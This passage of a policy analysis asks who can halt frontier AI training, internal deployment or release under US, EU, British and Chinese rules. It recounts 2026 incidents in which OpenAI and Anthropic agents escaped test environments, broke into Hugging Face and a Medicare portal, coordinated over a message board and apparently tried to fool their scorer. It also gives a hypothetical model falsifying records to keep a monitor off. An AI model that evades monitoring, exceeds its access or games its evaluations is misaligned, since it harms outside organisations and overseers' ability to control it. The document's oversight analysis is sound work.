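Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required anyone auditing AI under state law to enrol with a state agency. Better auditors would make the reports California receives more reliable. Neither text would have let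 an auditor stop a training run.

### Has Washington created a licence without a law?

The US government's powers are harder to determine because the official text conflicts with the events of 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the order as saying that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

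Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Export controls restrict supply to foreigners, and a company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to withdraw the service from everyone. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it.

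The think tank, which is on the political left, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. It is right about the effect on release, since one company lost access to its market and another delayed its launch after a request. But a normal licence has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and the framework offers the public none of these. Companies therefore cannot know what they must do to pass, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is judging safety or favouring its allies. The think tank's example is a president who lets one party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

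In practice, the US government can block a release, at least temporarily. Nothing published suggests that it reviews training runs or internal deployment. Export controls can also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, so in principle they could bar some employees from using a model, but this would not stop the work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed it too, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers:

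- It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

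The accord is unusual in covering training as well as deployment, but the auditor's role does not include judging whether a training run should go ahead. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company has decided to review one action in 1,000, the auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report.

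The company also chooses the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. All the reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, mentioned "consequences" but did not say what they would be, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Ordinary law might fill a small part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that advertised its compliance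 but had never hired an auditor. A developer whose auditor was merely lenient would probably not face action.

In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that the leader of every major American lab had committed to robust controls and several layers of audit. He has a point, because safety frameworks had differed widely and at least one draft, from xAI, had contained no conditions for halting anything. Reports that go straight to a board committee are also harder for a chief executive to suppress. The signatories add that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, so the accord could lead to stronger rules.

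In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Görgen is much harsher, objecting that companies whose agents had just escaped their limits won the right to police themselves. He is right that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. But he slightly overstates the problem when he writes that the accord hands audits over to the companies' boards, since an outside auditor does the work and the board receives the result. Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, with a launch expected by early 2027.

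The auditor of a listed American company also reports to a committee of the board, but the company must publish the auditor's opinion, and a public regulator inspects the auditor. The accord includes a similar committee but not a published opinion or inspection by a public regulator.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in any government but no legal power over developers. It tests models with their developers' permission, and Parliament has not passed a law requiring developers to give it. The US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

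Testing by agreement has advantages. Developers may share an unreleased model more freely with testers who cannot fine them, and the institute does not have to wait for a court to settle what counts as internal deployment. The institute also publishes research that a company would have less reason to publish, such as its work on how quickly AI is getting better at hacking.

This arrangement is weak because a developer can decide which model the institute sees, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The institute also has a reason to avoid offending the developers it relies on for access. The directors' blunt letter to Burnham suggests that it is still willing to speak frankly. But the letter was a general warning, and criticising one company's next model by name would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

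### China's checks before a public launch

China requires some developers to pass a government check before release. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if their services to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials can demand explanations of the training data and the algorithm, and can order a provider to suspend its service. The measures also set conditions on the data used to train the models.

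China can block a chatbot's public release more directly than the EU can, because the developer has to go to the regulator first. But the assessments focus on what a model tells its users, including politically forbidden content. A model could give only acceptable answers and still be good at escaping from its developer's computers. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control, but it is guidance and does not require developers to get a licence before training a model.

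The measures also exempt companies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer could use its strongest model to build a successor without passing the assessment. Other Chinese laws and the Communist Party's influence over companies may let the state intervene. These powers apply to companies in general, and outsiders can seldom see how the government uses them.

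### The powers side by side

The table shows the strongest power each regime provides at each stage. It leaves out general powers, such as a court's power to order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit.

| Regime | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Receive documents: notice of very large models | Disputed; testing and conditions if the act applies | Block, within the EU |
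| SB 53, California | Receive documents: framework and incident reports | Receive documents: summaries of risk assessments | Receive documents: a report on each new frontier model |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Receive documents | Receive documents | Receive documents |
| US order of June 2026 and export controls | None known | None known, apart from possible limits on foreign staff | Block, in practice |
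| White House accord | Test controls, by an auditor the company chooses | The same, if "deployment" includes internal use | Test controls, by an auditor the company chooses |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Test, if the developer agrees | Test, if the developer agrees | Test and publish, on agreed terms |
| Interim Measures, China | Impose conditions on data for public services | None under these measures | Block |

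All three governments that can block a model do so at release, partly because officials already know how to keep unsafe products such as cars and medicines off the market. A launch is also public and hard to miss, whereas a training run happens inside a data centre and an internal deployment may begin with a message to staff.

### Who could stop work on the successor?

Suppose the company in the running case is in San Francisco and sells its older models in Europe. It finishes training its newest model on 4 January 2027, waits 14 days and then lets researchers use it to develop a successor. On 25 January, the safety lead discovers that the model has falsified an experiment's records to keep a monitor switched off.

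Officials in California might know nothing yet. If the company sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the next one is due on 31 March, 72 days after the work began. The falsified records could require an earlier report, because SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the model uses it to subvert monitoring outside a test. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If the company decides on the day of the discovery that it does, it has until 9 February to tell the state. New York's 72-hour limit could require a similar report by 28 January. Officials in both states could then ask questions and perhaps seek a penalty for a broken promise, but neither law lets them order the researchers to stop.

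The European Commission might know the model exists from a notice about its size. It could ask the company about its safety practices, and an employee could use the whistleblower tool to tell the Commission about the monitor. The Commission could then demand access. The company would probably answer that the model is an internal research tool outside the act, and they might spend months in court over that. If the Commission won, it could evaluate the model, request safeguards and fine the company if it refused. Its power to withdraw or recall a model would be of little use, because this one was never on sale.

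Officials in Washington could object informally, and a company that remembered what happened to Anthropic in June would listen. They could also make the eventual release difficult. But no published rule requires the company to tell them about the work beforehand. The British institute would know about the work only if the company had invited it, and could then warn the company and perhaps the prime minister.

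Under the accord, the company's internal team should discover the problem and report it to the board committee. The external auditor might also report it if its audit covered that week. The committee must then ensure that the company fixes the monitor, which need not mean suspending the research. To suspend the research, the committee would need either authority from the board or the chief executive's agreement. The board could order the chief executive to stop the work that week, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the company could.

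## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who found out and who could intervene?

In four incidents in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic entered or probed other organisations' computer systems. The table shows who found out and who acted. "Not given" marks a detail missing from the accounts cited here.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Who ordered a halt | Who investigated |
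|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, after warnings from about 26 May | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; Hugging Face on 20 July, from OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI stopped the tests by 20 July | OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike; METR, with Redwood Research |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September; Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September | Not given | OpenAI; several Australian agencies |
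| US government sites | Summer | Not given | Not given | The public, by September | OpenAI, which paused training in September | Not given |
| Three organisations, Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | The public, on 30 July; notice to the three organisations not given | Anthropic, in the summer | Anthropic |

### Hugging Face: three warnings in seven weeks

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

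Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 16 July it announced the attack and said it had contacted law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

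In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

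These warnings came about 46, 14 and six days before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alert is more troubling for human control because staff noticed the activity, connected it to the right test and let the test run. Better detection would have helped only if it had also changed that decision.

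Information also failed to reach the people in charge. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. One of their teams had seen messages on it in May, and responders had identified it in June.

OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later it received an alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating that alert, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and compared findings with Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on 20 July, the day it made the connection. The break-in had begun nine days earlier, and Hugging Face had ended it on 13 July.

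OpenAI had full authority over its own computers, but it took several days to shut everything down. It stopped the tests by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI credits "responders" and the company in general with these steps. Its Safety Advisory Group and its parent foundation's safety committee had a role in reviewing the repairs, but OpenAI does not say that either ordered a halt.

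### Medicare: where the 84 days went

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health body. It then entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal holds aggregated figures, not patients' medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

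In Australian time, the access happened early on 19 June and OpenAI reported it on 10 September, 83 days later. The usual count of 84 days starts from 18 June, the date of the access in California. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so the company took up to 54 days to discover it and at least another 29 to report it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of past training and evaluation runs, during which it found the incident. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI selected material for people to examine. That helps to explain the 54 days, but not the 29 days.

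OpenAI explained the second delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). This reason has some merit, since an early warning can be wrong, and Lehane points out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know immediately. But Services Australia, which runs the portal, was still confirming the security flaw on 15 September, so somebody else could probably have used it throughout those 29 days. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI could have reported the flaw in August and sent the full analysis later.

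OpenAI accepts most of this criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response. Lehane said the response should have been "a lot faster". He promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but he did not commit to a deadline. OpenAI would therefore still decide when it was confident enough to tell them.

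The Australian government was also slow, in ways that a stricter deadline for developers would not have fixed. Its systems never detected the intrusion. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and they opened it about 35 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days later.

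### Two incidents with fewer dates

In the US case, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents probed government websites. Probing a site does not necessarily mean breaking into it, so this incident may have been less serious than the other three. It is impossible to say how much of the delay came from not noticing and how much from not reporting without knowing when OpenAI found out.

Anthropic disclosed the three breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the first breach happened in April, at least 91 days passed before the public learned of it. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing old records, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, and it deserves credit for doing that review.

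### Outside investigators, on OpenAI's terms

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

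METR had separately described what independent investigators would need for a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It got only part of this:

| What a thorough inquiry needs | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
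| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Tests on the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing the main model too. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in similar situations.

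Even with these limits, METR provided figures that OpenAI had not. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tests, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither account is obviously right, but without METR the public would have had only OpenAI's.

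METR could not rule out that agents had altered some of the records. It also had too many transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it cannot be sure the model never misled it. METR caught some of the model's mistakes, including a draft figure that left out a large amount of data.

The agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and how the behaviour had developed during training. METR therefore investigated what the agents did, but not why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or who could have overruled them. The public has only OpenAI's account of those last two questions, which bear most directly on human control.

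A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for inviting the team back twice with more data, which improved the findings. But METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The commenter's criticism is fair even if OpenAI behaved generously, because investigators who need an invitation have a reason to avoid offending the company.

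The Australian investigation had a different weakness. The prime minister's department ran a "rapid review" with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which had itself failed to notice the intrusion. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Much of the detailed timeline became public only because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it in parliament.

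### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of models its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests. It is now extending this monitoring to training and evaluation, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alerted teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also promises to clarify who has the right to pause or end a test, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

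The pause rule is the most useful of these changes because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the test continued despite a real alert. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause the test, provided the system had classed the alert as serious enough to page them.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after it knew what to look for. OpenAI announced new controls a few weeks before its September pause, but they did not prevent the escape that Business Standard gives as the reason for the pause. Some of the controls were still unfinished, so the escape does not prove that they will fail.

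### Failures to see, tell and stop

These incidents involved three kinds of failure. In a failure to see, nobody who could act knows what is happening. In a failure to tell, somebody knows but does not inform the people affected, often because no law requires it. In a failure to stop, somebody knows but cannot or will not halt the activity.

OpenAI failed to notice its agents attacking Hugging Face, and when its staff saw the earlier warnings, they failed to stop the tests permanently. Law enforcement heard about the attack by 16 July but could hardly have stopped the tests, because nobody had yet identified the company running them. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face with little delay.

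In the Medicare case, OpenAI mainly failed to detect the incident quickly, and then failed to report it promptly. A law requiring it to report within 72 hours of documenting the incident would have cut the delay from 83 days to about 57. The rest would have remained because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident. At the time, companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report.

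Once Australia knew, it could do little to OpenAI. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law and, separately, that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Neither claim is a court's judgment. Maurice Chiodo, who co-wrote *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised access to computers. He may be right, but a prosecution would have punished the intrusion months after it happened.

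Anthropic found its breaches in a later review, so it had at least failed to notice them when they happened. The incident involving US government sites could have been a failure to notice, a failure to report, or both.

These cases happened during tests and other internal use, so they don't show what happens when a company mistakenly approves a dangerous model for release. They may also make released models look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI says that in early experiments its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for its public products. The cases are better evidence about internal use, though they include only the incidents that somebody found.

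The incidents also show that the power to stop a test is of little use to someone who does not know about it. OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with the legal power to order this would have had no reason to do so unless OpenAI had passed on the alert.

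## What would an outside authority over training and release need in order to work?

To stop a test like OpenAI's in time, an outside authority would need steady information from inside the company, people able to judge it, and the power to give orders the company could not ignore. No existing law clearly provides all of this for training and internal use.

Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would come closer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes it as more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Congress has not passed a similar law, but Democrats take control of both houses in January and their leaders want a bill, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

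### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed rules would require a developer to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece that attacks the plan but summarises it in detail. The developer would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators, without necessarily publishing it.

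The developer would write the risk assessment, so this rule alone would not let anyone refuse a training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, supports the requirement but doubts that a legislature could word it so that a determined company would find it hard to game. He asks who would decide what an assessment must contain and whether it was good enough.

The power to refuse comes with mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. They would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also attack the company's defences to see whether a thief could steal the weights or algorithmic secrets. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block commercial release, internal deployment or training. An official would make that decision even if a private organisation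 had run the tests.

Amodei would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would let the government learn about problems without waiting for the next formal test.

The wait before a much more capable model may help build its successor would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Work on alignment, security and safety would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

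The company in the running case finished training on 4 January 2027. A 60-day wait would have kept its model off capability research until 5 March, and a 90-day wait until 4 April. If the model had falsified records during exempt safety work and the safety lead had noticed on 25 January, she would have had at least 39 days to investigate before it could work on its successor's capabilities.

Finally, an agency would control the pace of all frontier AI development. It would set capability thresholds, attach safety and security requirements to each, and block any model that passed a threshold without meeting its requirements. Amodei suggests the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, for this job. He prefers blocking to a cap on computing power. One advantage is that a developer with better safeguards could earn permission to go further, which a fixed cap would not allow.

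To block a model after testing, officials would need to show that its risk was unacceptable, whereas the pacing rule would require them to show only that the model had crossed the threshold and that a required safeguard was missing. The pacing rule would be much easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was close. It is also far stricter than the leaked bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which required an imminent danger.

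A developer could contest a block through "a defined administrative process", which a bill would have to spell out. American companies can normally challenge a final agency decision in federal court, which can overturn it if the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. But a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so the agency would also need a fast internal appeal. Similarly, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halts a clinical trial, it has 30 days to answer a company's complete response to its concerns.

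A company might also ignore the order. Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz (2026) describes it, would tie civil penalties to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Amodei would also keep existing liability law, so complying with the rules would not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. States could go further than the federal law in most areas.

Some politicians think a law of this kind would still permit too much. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The bill would avoid arguments about the length of a waiting period, but officials would still need a test for "too powerful" and inspectors to apply it.

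### What embedded evaluators do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training process and its finished models. His precedent was bank examiners, who may also work inside the firms they supervise, but a regulator employs them and can act on what they report. Under the legislation he proposed, evaluators could likewise come from the government, or from private organisations it licenses.

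Anthropic's version is voluntary, and no regulator backs it. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

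Excluding architecture could matter for human control. Today's monitors often depend on reading the reasoning a model writes out. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally, an evaluator would want to know before training began.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than those of an earlier review, when Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

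Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in that tier, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

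An evaluator's income also affects its independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it should be able to keep operating if it loses access to one developer. A commercial evaluator whose largest customer was Anthropic would find it harder to withstand losing that access. The source of the money matters too, because a donor can also have interests in the industry.

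Companies have reason to worry about confidentiality, because an evaluator with employee-like access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A licensing authority would probably have to set security standards for evaluators as well as developers.

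METR has shown that an outside reviewer can contradict its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was part of an earlier project that McCandlish, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, described as separate from the embedded programme. But METR could only publish its disagreement. If its six staff at Anthropic found a dangerous training run, they could warn the company and, after any redactions, the public, but no announced term would let them halt the run.

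They might also fail to find it. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is right that six people are too few, but they could still do useful work if they chose what to examine and the company did not know their choice in advance.

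### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four will examine something that matters:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
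- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access.

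The rules about talking to staff are the clearest shortfall. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Head Topics, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

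Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections would help in a dispute over a test result, but would do much less for an on-call engineer who thought her manager had wrongly let a test continue, because the company would learn that she had come forward.

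By early December, Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a narrower pilot with four. Neither company had given or promised an outsider the power to stop anything.

### What an audit can establish

Access is useful to a regulator only if the regulator knows how far to trust the resulting conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence an audit warrants. As the levels rise, the auditor takes less of the company's information on trust, and the focus widens from mainly a particular system to the company as a whole.

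| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | Best current practice; proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk overall, as well as in one system | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
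| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | The same, with more confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a dishonest company | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test the company's claim that researchers can follow 70% of the successor's reasoning steps on a sample the company supplied, and confirm it. At AAL-2, she might draw her own sample from the training records and interview the staff, so she could discover that the research manager had picked easy cases. She would need AAL-4 to rule out altered records or a hidden second training run.

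METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots look closer to AAL-1, though they include some deep access. Nobody has officially graded either arrangement.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. If a regulator allowed a training run because the monitors worked, its permission could likewise lapse as soon as an engineer changed the monitors.

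The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a careful AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer was reckless. They give the auditor no authority to act on that conclusion. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became compulsory. That interest does not make the scale wrong, but because of it a public body should decide which level the law requires.

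### When Boeing's staff certified for the regulator

A regulator can have full legal power to refuse approval and still leave most of the judgments to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

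Boeing's 737 MAX had a software system called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The transportation department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about this change. The FAA had handed most of the certification work to Boeing, including work on MCAS.

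Faulty sensor readings activated Boeing's MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee investigated and obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing representatives who formally worked for the FAA, though Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Of those who responded, 39% reported potential undue pressure.

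Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It kept delegation but made several changes:

- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf and gives them advisers they can contact directly.
- Managers may not interfere with those employees, and there are penalties for doing so.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS.
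- For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the findings.

The last change is probably the most useful for AI. A regulator can let a company run routine tests, as long as the regulator itself judges anything new or dangerous. In the running case, the company's engineers could count how many planted faults the monitors caught, but the agency's own staff should decide whether those faults resembled what the new model might do.

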